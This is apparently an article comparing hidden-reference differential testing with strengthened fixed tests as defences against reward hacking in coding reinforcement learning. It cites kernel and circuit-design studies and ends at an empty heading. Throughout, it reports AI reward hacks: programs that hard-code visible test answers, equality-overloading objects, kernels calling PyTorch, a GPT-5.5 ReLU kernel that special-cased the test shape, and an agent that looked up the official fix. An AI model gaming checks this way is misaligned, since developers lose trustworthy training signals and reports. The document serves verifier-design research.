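# Comparison with a hidden reference implementation as a defence against reward hacking in coding reinforcement learning

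## How coding environments score programs, with fixed tests and with a reference

Developers train coding models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, other code runs it and gives a numerical reward if it works, and the training procedure makes programs of the rewarded kind more likely. No human needs to read the programs, so a developer can repeat the cycle a very large number of times. The result depends on the check, which in most setups is a fixed list of test cases. A program can pass them all without performing the task that the test author had in mind. In an alternative from software engineering, the developer hides a correct program from the model, runs both programs on the same freshly generated inputs, and gives the reward only if the outputs agree.

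### From a program to a reward

The *policy* is the model in training. An *environment* consists of a task, a workspace where the policy can write and often run code, and a *verifier*, the code that decides whether an attempt earns the reward. A *rollout* is one attempt by the policy at one task. It may be a single written answer to a competition puzzle, or it may include many commands, file inspections and edits when the task is to fix a bug in a large codebase.

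For puzzles, the verifier is simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report that popularised this kind of training, describes running the model's answer to a competition problem against predefined test cases. Scoring changes to a codebase takes more care, because the policy can change files there. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026), which trains an agent to fix reported bugs, scores each attempt in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment). The scoring code resets the codebase to its starting state, applies the policy's changes, restores the protected test files in case the policy altered them, and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass, and 0 otherwise.

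All-or-nothing scoring is still the usual choice, but some developers reward a program in proportion to the share of tests it passes, hoping to give the policy something to learn from on hard problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two schemes on three base models in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They found no reliable gain from partial credit, which could even reinforce programs that overfit the tests.

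A reward of 1 does not yet determine how strongly training should push. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), settles this by having the policy attempt each task several times and scoring the attempts against one another. The rollouts on one task that the algorithm scores together form a *group*. *WEAVE* (2026), a set of training tasks drawn from the history of real code, uses groups of 8. DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16 on 32 questions at a time, and over the 10,400 steps of its first model, which also trained on mathematics and logic, that comes to more than five million scored answers. Let m be the average reward in a group and s the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. A rollout that earns reward r then has the *advantage*

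$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

and the update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative one less so.

Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If one passing program solves the problem and the other copies the expected outputs from the test file, both still get +1.73, because the advantage depends only on the rewards. If the copying program is the only one to pass, its advantage rises to +2.65. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut most strongly on tasks too hard for honest attempts. Once all eight rollouts use the shortcut, every advantage is zero, and training on the task no longer favours a real solution.

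Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

### False passes, false fails and reward hacking

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a wrong program that earns the reward, and a *false fail* is a correct program that does not. Both mislead the policy, because false passes reinforce bad code and false fails discourage good code. In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. A sound verifier would have no false passes and a complete one no false fails, but Barr and colleagues warn that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

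*Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, sort reward hacks in code into 54 categories, including editing the tests, targeting specific test cases and manipulating time limits. Reward hacking overlaps with false passes, but either can occur without the other. An honest attempt with a bug that the tests happen to miss is a false pass, but few people would call it a hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, likewise does not treat a program as a hack merely because it passes the tests that the policy could read and fails the ones it could not. Conversely, an agent may find the official fix on the internet and submit it. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, reasonably counts this as hacking, but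 the program is correct, so no check of its outputs will catch it.

Training can strengthen a behaviour that earns false passes only if the model first produces it and the verifier rewards it reliably enough. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a verifier. When the verifier rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems at the first try, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. The model did not exploit a planted fault that fired only half the time.

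The test suites developers actually use seem to cause less reward hacking, at least in small models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A weak suite of this kind rewards the same wrong program every time it appears, yet the share of such programs among the rollouts did not grow over 400 training steps in any of the three models. Zhang interprets this as training picking up errors the models already made, with no sign of learned exploitation, and makes no claim about larger models or longer runs. Counting false passes also requires a standard of correctness, which may itself be faulty. Zhang used a second suite of about 105 tests per task, and could confirm that slightly under half of the 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that failed this suite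 were wrong.

### The parts of a reference comparison

*Fixed tests* are inputs with expected outputs that someone wrote before training. They are hidden if the policy cannot read them and visible otherwise. A *reference implementation*, or reference, is a program the developer treats as correct. *Reference comparison* rewards the policy for writing a program, the candidate, whose outputs match the reference's on generated inputs.

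Software engineers call the technique differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use at the computer maker DIGITAL, where McKeeman and his colleagues generated random C programs, ran each one through several compilers, and treated any disagreement as a likely bug. Barr and colleagues trace the idea further back, to Davis and Weyuker's "pseudo-oracle", a second version of a program that a different team writes independently. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han report engineers at Google using the technique to run two versions of their software on the same input.

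McKeeman liked this method because it used computer time instead of the human effort of working out the right answer in advance. He didn't assume that any of the compilers was correct, and most of the bugs he found were in the ones he had brought in for comparison. A training environment that uses a reference treats one program as correct, so where that program has a bug, a candidate must reproduce the bug to earn the reward.

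The *harness* is everything that runs the comparison. Its first part is an *input generator*, the code that draws valid inputs, which can be hard to write. When McKeeman's group fed random characters to a compiler, the inputs rarely got past its first stage, and the group had to work up through seven levels of increasingly well-formed programs to test the deeper logic. For training, the generator should also produce only inputs for which the task statement determines the correct output, because a disagreement on any other input isn't evidence of a mistake.

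The harness runs the candidate and the reference on each input and passes both outputs to the *comparator*, the code that decides whether they count as equal. Strict equality is often the wrong rule. Two correct programs may round a decimal number differently, so McKeeman's group printed only a few significant digits. *SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) gives an example from JavaScript. When a script asks for the text of a certain kind of function, one browser engine includes the function's name and two others omit it, and the language standard permits both. Such cases are common. In a two-day run that flagged every difference between engines, Srinivasan and colleagues collected over 10,000 distinct findings, far too many to check by hand. An engineer hunting for bugs can sample the findings and discard the harmless ones, but in a training run nobody sorts them, and the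 comparator's output becomes the reward. A comparator that is too strict produces false fails, and one that is too loose accepts wrong outputs that the policy can learn to exploit.

The comparison is meaningful only if the candidate program is isolated. It should run in its own process, taking an input and returning an output, with no access to the reference's files or memory or to the scoring code. A candidate that could call the reference would match it on every input without solving the problem. For the same reason, the harness should draw the inputs only after the policy has finished writing the program.

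Write p for the candidate, f for the reference, D for the distribution from which the generator draws, and C for the comparator, with C = 1 when it accepts a pair of outputs. The reward on n drawn inputs is

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C\big(p(x_i), f(x_i)\big) = 1 \text{ for all } i = 1,\dots,n, \quad x_i \sim D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The corresponding rule for fixed tests gives a reward of 1 if p(x) matches the stored answer y for every pair (x, y) on the list. Reference comparison replaces the listed inputs with newly drawn ones and the stored answers with the reference's outputs. Because the reference supplies the answers, a developer can draw a thousand new inputs without having to know the answer to each.

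### Three programs for one function

For example, a program might have to take a whole number n from 0 to 10,000 and return the nth Fibonacci number, in the sequence that starts with 0 and 1 and where each later number is the sum of the previous two. The fixed tests, which the policy can read, list the inputs 0, 1, 10 and 30 with the answers 0, 1, 55 and 832,040.

Suppose it produces a different program in each of three rollouts. The *lookup program* stores the four listed answers and returns 0 for every other n. The *cached program* stores the same four answers and returns them when n is on the list, but for any other n it computes the correct answer by working up the sequence with addition. The *plain program* stores nothing and computes every answer by addition.

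| Program | Output for n = 10 (on the list) | Output for n = 17 (a random draw) | Fixed tests | Reference comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 55 | 0 | pass | reject |
| Cached | 55 | 1,597 | pass | pass |
| Plain | 55 | 1,597 | pass | pass |

Fixed tests give all three the same reward, so in a group containing all three the lookup program gains as much as the plain one. Reference comparison rejects the lookup program as soon as one draw misses its four stored inputs, and with 10,001 possible values of n a single draw is nearly always enough. (Wrong programs that fail on only a few inputs are much harder to catch.)

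The cached program should pass even though it contains the test answers, because it returns the right number for every valid input. Storing frequently needed answers and computing the others is an ordinary way to save time, and engineers do it deliberately. Rules that inspect source code have trouble distinguishing this from cheating. The detection rule in *Countdown-Code* flags any solution that copies specific values from the visible tests, so, read literally, it would flag both the cached program and the lookup program. A table of the first hundred Fibonacci numbers has an obvious use, but a table of exactly the four values on the test list raises the question of why the policy produced it. That matters for studying the policy's habits, but a reward for correct programs should not penalize the cached program, since it works as a Fibonacci function.

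The policy could write the lookup program only because it could read the tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which searches verifiers for faults before training starts, lists scoring on visible tests alone as one way a verifier can end up rewarding code that does not implement the function. Hiding the tests would prevent the lookup program but not the wrong programs in Zhang's study, which look like honest attempts and passed because three tests left most of the function unchecked.

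Views differ on how an environment should handle programs that pass its tests without being correct. One view is that it should score every candidate against a hidden reference on fresh random inputs. Another is that fixed tests are good enough once developers hide them from the policy and add many more cases. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed verifier holds up against a policy that keeps improving, so developers must keep repairing their verifiers and monitor what the policy does during training.

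## The case for requiring a hidden reference and fresh random inputs

Developers who train models to write graphics-processor code or circuit designs often score the results by comparing their outputs with a trusted program's on random inputs. No published author appears to argue that every coding environment should require this method, so the general requirement is an extrapolation from these tasks. The extrapolation is fairly natural because most of the reasons for using the method have little to do with graphics processors or circuits.

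### What fresh inputs and a reference add

During training, a model attempts the same tasks many times. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write circuit designs, using about 3,100 problems and 300 steps with a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts problems rather than attempts, the model saw each problem about 12 times and made several attempts each time. When the tests are fixed, even if they are hidden, a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

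When the inputs are drawn afresh each time, a wrong program that passes on one visit to a problem may fail on the next, and the more inputs it gets wrong, the lower its average reward. The policy has no fixed list to fit, so to earn the reward every time, its program has to agree with the reference on practically everything the generator can produce. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the model did not exploit a planted fault that fired only half the time, which suggests that training has trouble picking up an unreliable false pass. Still, a program that is wrong on one input in a million would pass nearly every time. It is also unclear how much harm a fixed list does in practice, because wrong programs did not become more common in the small models that Zhang trained on a leaky test suite.

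The reference also removes the work of writing answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a language model writes only an input generator, and trusted human solutions supply the outputs, so a mistake by the model cannot put a wrong answer into the tests. The project stores these tests instead of drawing fresh inputs each time. When no trusted solution exists, the reward needs another standard. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) has a model generate inputs and bases the reward on how the candidates' outputs compare with one another. This comparison will not reveal a mistake that most candidates share.

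Reference comparison also tests special-case code, such as the cached Fibonacci program, by its outputs, so nobody has to decide whether a stored value looks suspicious.

A weak fixed list of test inputs looks much like a strong one until someone checks it with more inputs. Zhu and colleagues cite a false-pass rate of up to 60% for APPS, a well-known collection of programming-contest problems. If developers cannot tell which of their lists are weak, a rule that applies to all of them is safer than letting developers keep the ones they think are good, even though fresh random inputs take extra computation.

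### The protocol

Suppose a group of rollouts on one task has just finished. A harness that follows the full protocol scores it in eight steps.

1. Collect the submissions. The harness waits for every rollout in the group to finish and copies the programs to a place where the policy can't edit them. No candidate can change once the inputs exist.

2. Draw a seed, the number from which a random generator produces a repeatable sequence. Because the harness draws it only now, the policy could not have found the inputs in a file or printed them during a trial run. The harness records the seed so that a developer who doubts a score can replay the comparison. One seed serves the whole group. If each rollout had its own inputs, two copies of the same wrong program could receive opposite rewards, and the advantage would reflect luck.

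3. Generate the inputs. Ordinary random values should come with boundary cases, to catch programs that work only on typical inputs. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, a system for training models to write graphics-processor code, include empty arrays, arrays of zeros and values large enough to overflow. The inputs must also be valid, and some of those generated in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* violated hidden constraints of the problem.

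4. Run the reference in a separate process and store its outputs where no candidate can read them. This prevents a candidate from calling the reference or finding its answers in memory. It also gives the harness a chance to discard bad inputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, ran their references on 1,000 combinations of problem and input type before testing any candidate, and dropped two that gave errors or meaningless numbers.

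5. Run each candidate on the same inputs, in its own process and with limits on time and memory. A crash or an endless loop then costs only the rollout that caused it. The harness should also distinguish a faulty program from a faulty machine. Cheng and colleagues put a task back in the queue if the worker running it crashes or stops responding, but return a failure at once if the candidate's own code caused the error.

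6. Serialise the outputs, that is, convert them to plain data such as a list of numbers with its type and shape. In Python a program can return an object that carries its own definition of equality, and that definition can declare the object equal to anything. Deshpande and colleagues mention this trick, operator overloading, among the hacks that earlier researchers studied. Plain data has no behaviour of its own. The format must be one that cannot run code when the harness loads it, which rules out Python's built-in pickle format.

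7. Compare the outputs in a process that has never loaded the candidate's code. The comparator checks type and shape as well as values, with a numerical tolerance where the task needs one. The separate process protects the comparator from tampering.

8. Give the reward if every output agrees, and return nothing else. If the policy also received the failing inputs and the expected outputs, it could fit them on its next attempt. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model which learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust its outputs to those tests without fixing the bug.

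The sequence combines precautions from several systems, but its timing is stricter than they describe. Cheng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both describe random inputs, but neither group describes a harness that draws the seed only after the policy has submitted its work.

### Graphics-processor kernels

A *kernel* is a small program that performs one numerical operation on a graphics processor, or GPU. Engineers write kernels to make an existing calculation faster, so a slower program that defines the right answer usually exists already. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 250 tasks, each of which gives the model such a program as a class called `Model`, written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. Each task also has one function that creates the random inputs and another that creates the values that set up the class. In one task, `Model`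 multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 one.

The model must write a replacement class, `ModelNew`, that computes the same result faster. A hundred tasks contain a single operation, another hundred contain a short chain of operations, and fifty contain a complete neural network. The harness runs both classes on five random inputs, which always have the same shape but different values, and compares the outputs. Then it measures how long each class takes.

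In KernelBench, the reference is the task statement, so the model has read it. Only the randomly drawn input values and the reference's outputs can stay hidden, and the ban on using the reference has to mean that the model's code can't call it. KernelBench therefore shows that comparison on random inputs is practical, but it isn't an example of a hidden reference.

Ouyang and colleagues test on random inputs because no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input, so any practical check has to be partial. They expect random inputs to work well for kernels because the difficulty of kernels lies more in arithmetic than in branching logic. When they ran 100 generated kernels on 100 random inputs each, 50 were right every time and 19 returned wrong values every time. The others failed to compile, crashed or returned outputs of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on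 some inputs and wrong on others, so testing on five inputs would have given the same results as testing on 100.

That finding applies to kernels with unintentional errors, and stronger models have since found ways to get past tests that use random inputs. One KernelBench task asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The generator for this task drew only numbers between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed with a measured speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues caught it by flipping the signs of the inputs. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models they tested wrote a kernel that passed on the standard random inputs but failed when they rescaled or negated those inputs.

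The policy could not have known the values in advance, but it could read the generator and see that none would be negative. Fresh inputs don't catch a shortcut that works for every value the generator can draw. The remedy is a generator that covers a wider range of values. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* adds one that draws from a mix of distributions, including some with negative and very large values.

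The same study tests the claim that outputs are a better guide than appearances. Zhang and colleagues took 453 kernels that had passed all their input types and run faster than PyTorch, and asked two language models to look for cheating in the source code. Both models flagged the same six. Manual review found that two of the six were legitimate. Their loops had a fixed length that matched the size given in the task, which is standard practice in kernel writing. In one of them, fixing the length at 64 allows the compiler to unroll the loop and keep all the intermediate values in fast memory, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Comparing outputs had correctly passed both kernels, but it had also passed the other four, which Zhang and colleagues judged to be real hacks. Comparing outputs can therefore avoid rejecting good specialised code, but inspection is still useful for catching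 hacks that it misses.

The tolerance used to compare outputs also matters. A kernel that adds a million numbers in parallel adds them in a different order from PyTorch and gets a slightly different sum. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.001, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved rose from 83% to 99%. They argue that the stricter setting had been rejecting valid kernels, which in training would be wrongly marked as failures.

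KernelBench only evaluates models. Cheng and colleagues, at the GPU maker Moore Threads, use the same comparison as a training reward. Let q be the share of random tests on which a kernel matches PyTorch, and v its speed relative to PyTorch. The reward is

$$s = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the kernel fails to run, breaks the rules, or has } q = 0 \\ -0.5 + 0.5q & \text{if } 0 < q < 1 \\ 1 + \lambda \min\big(\max(v-1,\,0),\, v_{\max}\big) & \text{if } q = 1 \end{cases}$$

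where λ sets the weight of the speed bonus and v_max caps it. A kernel that is right on four tests out of five gets −0.1, and a fully correct one gets at least 1. Speed counts only once every test agrees, so skipping part of the calculation earns no bonus if the tests detect it. The partial credit departs from the strict protocol, and in a group where every other kernel scores −1 it would reinforce a wrong one.

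"Breaks the rules" mostly means that the kernel calls PyTorch to do the calculation. Such a kernel returns the right outputs, so Cheng and colleagues need a separate check of which PyTorch operations it calls. They report record results on KernelBench for their larger model, but its long training pipeline had several other new components, so the results are weak evidence for random comparison by itself.

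### Circuit designs

Engineers who design digital circuits in languages such as Verilog routinely compare a new design with one they trust, called a golden reference. Zhu and colleagues built this comparison into the training of CodeV-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their references are Verilog code from GitHub, and a language model wrote the task descriptions.

Their harness first analyses the reference to find its inputs, outputs, clock (the signal that paces the circuit) and reset signals. Then it simulates both designs on the same random inputs. If the circuit has no memory, it runs 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. A circuit with memory can respond differently to the same input depending on what came before, so the harness runs 100 sequences of 1,000 clock changes with a proper reset at the start, and another 100 with resets at random moments. It compares the outputs after every clock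 change, about 200,000 times for a typical circuit with memory. The reward is 1 if the answer has the required format and the outputs match every time, and 0 otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and then applied reinforcement learning with this reward. The table shows the share of benchmark problems solved on the first try.

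| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v1.1 | 57.4% | 72.9% | 64.8% |
| RTLLM v2 | 57.2% | 68.0% | 64.7% |
| VerilogEval v2, from a specification | 65.2% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| VerilogEval v1, machine-written descriptions | 76.2% | 76.5% | 81.0% |

The small model's gains on RTLLM are large and put it ahead of its teacher model. This shows that a reward based on comparing outputs on random inputs can train a capable model. But the experiments include no training run on fixed tests, so they don't show whether this reward prevents reward hacking better than fixed tests would.

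Zhu and colleagues provide more informative evidence by testing the harness directly. They compared it with test programs that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, had written for the same circuits. When they submitted each golden reference as its own candidate, their harness wrongly rejected 0.3% and the model-written tests 7.6%. They then had DeepSeek-V3 plant subtle errors in circuits with memory. Random comparison with the reference caught 65% of the altered designs, and the model-written tests caught 40%. The harness therefore made fewer errors of both kinds, but about a third of the altered designs still passed after some 200,000 comparisons each. Some of the planted changes may have been harmless, and others probably affect the output only after a particular series of inputs that random draws seldom produce.

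Hardware engineers have a stronger option in formal equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits agree on every possible input. *VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of how models write Verilog, contrasts it with simulation. The proof takes more computation and also requires a reference design. *EARL* (2025) uses an equivalence checker in training. A candidate design must first compile and have the right inputs and outputs, and it earns the full reward only if the checker finds it equivalent to the reference. A reference can also help before reinforcement learning starts. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) feeds random signals to the reference and to several generated designs, records which output signals are right in each, and uses the results to build a dataset of preferred and rejected code.

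### Where the requirement fits best

The method is easiest to apply to pure functions, whose output depends only on their input. A function that sorts a list or parses a date needs no network, clock or database, so the harness can run it thousands of times and get the same output for the same input.

A hidden reference suits optimisation tasks equally well, because the slow version of the program already provides one. Kernel writing is one example. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* applies the idea to ordinary programming problems, using human solutions both to check correctness and to time larger workloads.

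When a developer ports a program to a new platform or translates it into a new programming language, the original program defines what the new one should do. Cheng and colleagues train models to write kernels for both CUDA, the standard system for programming NVIDIA's GPUs, and Moore Threads' equivalent, using the same kind of PyTorch program as the reference for both. The objection that a candidate has to reproduce the reference's bugs is also weaker for porting and translation, because a program that replaces an old system may need to reproduce its quirks to avoid disrupting the software that depends on it.

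Bug repair in a large codebase suits this method less well. The natural reference is the official fix, but a bug report may concern a web page or an installation script, for which there is no obvious way to generate random inputs. The policy may also be able to find the official fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training Xiaomi's language model, describes an agent that guessed a bug was "likely fixed in later versions" of the software and checked the package index to see which versions existed. The developers now remove build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could expose the fix before training starts.

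## The case for fixed tests that are hidden and strengthened

*The Verification Horizon* reports that bug repairs and other tasks set in real codebases have become a major source of training data for coding models. Developers usually score these tasks with hidden fixed tests. Defenders of this practice can admit that a short or careless set of tests makes a poor reward. They propose using a correct program to help improve the tests before training starts, then leaving that program out of the training environment.

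### From a merged pull request to a training task

On GitHub, a developer who has fixed a bug submits the change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the codebase if they accept it. The request often refers to a user's report of the bug, called an issue, and a careful developer includes tests for the repaired behaviour. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen Team automatically turns such requests into training tasks.

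A language model splits the merged change into a *fix patch*, which alters the program, and a *test patch*, which alters the tests. Chen and colleagues discard pull requests without tests and use the issue text as the task statement. An agent then sets up the software in a container, applies the test patch and writes a script that runs the tests, or writes new tests if the existing ones are hard to run. The script is accepted only if it fails without the fix patch and passes with it. Otherwise, the agent sees the result and tries again. These retries raised the share of pull requests that yielded a working task from 82.6% to 94%.

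A script could fail before the fix and pass after it without running the program, by searching the source files for a line that the fix adds. Another check, by a language model, rejects such scripts. When Claude Opus 4.5 built environments for 320 pull requests, 85.0% of its scripts met the first condition, but only 77.8% also passed the language model's check.

The pipeline started with 33.3 million pull requests and produced 807,693 tasks in about 53,000 codebases. It does not build an input generator for comparing candidates with the fix patch. The policy gets only the issue and the unrepaired codebase, as long as the developers have removed every trace of the fix.

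### Repairs with many correct outputs

One such task comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The issue proposed a warning for users who pass JSON text directly to a function, but didn't specify the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the official fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined one group of eight rollouts on this task in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* All eight added a warning, and the two that passed had reproduced the official sentence. Four others failed only because they had worded the warning differently, so the reward was training the policy to guess or remember a sentence.

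Comparing each candidate's warning with the official one would have made the same mistake. For each input x, the reference supplies one acceptable output, f(x), and the comparator has to decide from f(x) whether the candidate's output is acceptable too. This is easy for a sum of decimals, because all the acceptable answers lie close to f(x). Acceptable warnings needn't resemble one another, so somebody has to write a rule for what a warning must contain. The harness can apply that rule to the candidate's output without using f(x), so the rule is an ordinary test, such as "the function issues a deprecation warning and still reads the data".

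The same applies to repairs that add a function for other code to call, or change what a program leaves in a database. The argument is weaker where part of the behaviour has a single right answer. For example, comparison with a reference could check the data that the pandas function returns, while an ordinary test checks the warning.

### What a developer can do with a fixed list

A reviewer can read forty fixed tests before training and check whether the task statement justifies each one. If random inputs are generated during training instead, the reviewer can examine the generator and the comparator beforehand, but not the inputs that will determine the rewards. Fixed tests also make scores comparable over time.

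Because every rollout in a group faces the same tests, a developer can also use the pattern of passes and failures. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) merges tests that pass and fail together across a group, and gives more weight to tests that fewer kinds of patch pass. A model trained with this weighting and a method for crediting intermediate steps scored 38.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to Python projects, compared with 34.6% for all-or-nothing scoring. Rewarding the share of tests passed made performance collapse. Most repository tests check behaviour that already works, so a patch that changes nothing earns most of that reward. The advantage over reference comparison is modest, because a reference-comparison harness could use the same weighting if it drew one set of inputs per group.

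Fixed tests also take little compute to run. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a system that generates tests for programming puzzles, produces an average of 39 per problem. Running a candidate takes about 5.1 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is negligible compared with the time needed to generate rollouts and update the model.

### Using the reference once, before training

A developer can use a correct program to strengthen a fixed set of tests instead of running it during training. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used correct programs to strengthen HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with fewer than ten tests each on average. One task was to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's solution sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which loses the order, but it passed every original test.

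Their system, EvalPlus, gives ChatGPT the reference for a task and has it write about 30 difficult inputs. It then makes about a thousand more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It discards inputs that break the task's preconditions, which Liu, Xia and colleagues wrote by hand for 83 of the tasks. The reference supplies the right output for each remaining input. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

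Liu, Xia and colleagues found that a much shorter list of about 16 tests per task worked nearly as well. They selected the tests mainly by finding which ones caught wrong programs from other models. The short list lowered GPT-4's score by 10.4 points, to 78.0%, compared with 12.2 points for the full list. If most wrong programs fail on a few inputs that a developer can find in advance, drawing new inputs for every group adds little. But GPT-4 had not trained against those tests, and a policy that does may make mistakes that no earlier model made.

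Preparing tests offline also leaves time to remove bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* describes running new tests on solutions already labelled correct and limiting how many of those solutions the tests may reject. For one problem, the generated inputs were so large that most correct solutions ran out of time. For another, the new tests lowered the pass rate of solutions labelled correct by 7.33 percentage points, and manual inspection showed that the tests were valid and the solutions had real bugs. An automatic filter might have treated both cases alike. In a live comparison, nobody inspects the inputs, so the oversized ones would have made correct solutions fail.

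*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports that its generated tests for puzzles accept 91.4% of correct programs and reject 87.8% of wrong ones. Repository tests are harder to write. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a finding that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. The official fix is therefore valuable for checking new tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) keeps a test only if the official fix passes it, and its added tests lowered the success rates of ten repair agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests to reject them, and tries not to tie the new tests to details of the official fix.

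### How often the tests are wrong

The main criticism of fixed tests is that many of them are wrong to begin with, even in benchmarks that experts have checked. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on a second review. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers on each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

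| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the official fix that the task statement does not mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check extra functions that the statement does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

This is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely than others to have unfair tests, so the 59.4% shouldn't be applied to the other 362.

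OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgment, which left 200 tasks classed as broken, or 27.4% of the set. A separate review with five engineers per task found 249, or 34.1%. The overall estimate is about 30%. The flaws were overly strict tests, tests that cover too little, task statements that omit requirements, and misleading task statements. The engineers chose low test coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents did so for only 4.1%.

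OpenAI made these estimates itself, and it has a stake in them because the benchmarks are used to rank its models. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two results are compatible because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

Training sets get less checking than benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had two language models examine SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training. A test counted as unfair only if the models wrote a reasonable alternative fix and showed that the test rejected it. Of the 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a test. Even on the tasks that survived the audit, at least 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. The verdicts still depend on which fixes the models classed as reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect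 requirements without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both concluded that neither the issue nor the codebase established the requirement.

### Flaws that a reference would cure or copy

Comparison with a reference would help most when the tests have low coverage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used such a comparison to confirm that patches were wrong. They looked for a script that gave the same output on the original code and the official fix but a different output on the patch. This caught a pandas patch that passed every original test but ignored one of a function's arguments.

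Comparison with the official fix may not help when tests are too strict, because the unfair detail usually comes from that fix. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so valid solutions without it fail. A harness that called the function in both the official fix and the submission would reject those solutions too. It could compare the finished diagrams instead, but the request in the issue is only for "something like" a certain notation, so the comparator would still need a rule for acceptable differences.

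When a task statement omits requirements, random comparison could be stricter than the tests. The official fix for a task from sympy, a mathematics library, repairs three bugs in one function, but the task statement describes only one. A candidate that repairs only the described bug still differs from the official fix on inputs affected by the other two, and the harness is more likely to draw such an input as it draws more inputs. The developer would have to restrict the generator to the behaviour described in the statement. A misleading statement causes the same problem, because the reference follows the official behaviour instead.

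References also introduce errors. Liu, Xia and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's original solutions. One defective solution rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets. The team rewrote all the solutions before generating tests.

When a test unfairly enforces a requirement that the task statement omits, adding the requirement to the statement often fixes the problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this, and on one task a single added sentence raised the untrained model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a new audit without giving away the solution. They removed the tasks they could not repair.

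### Whether better tests train better models

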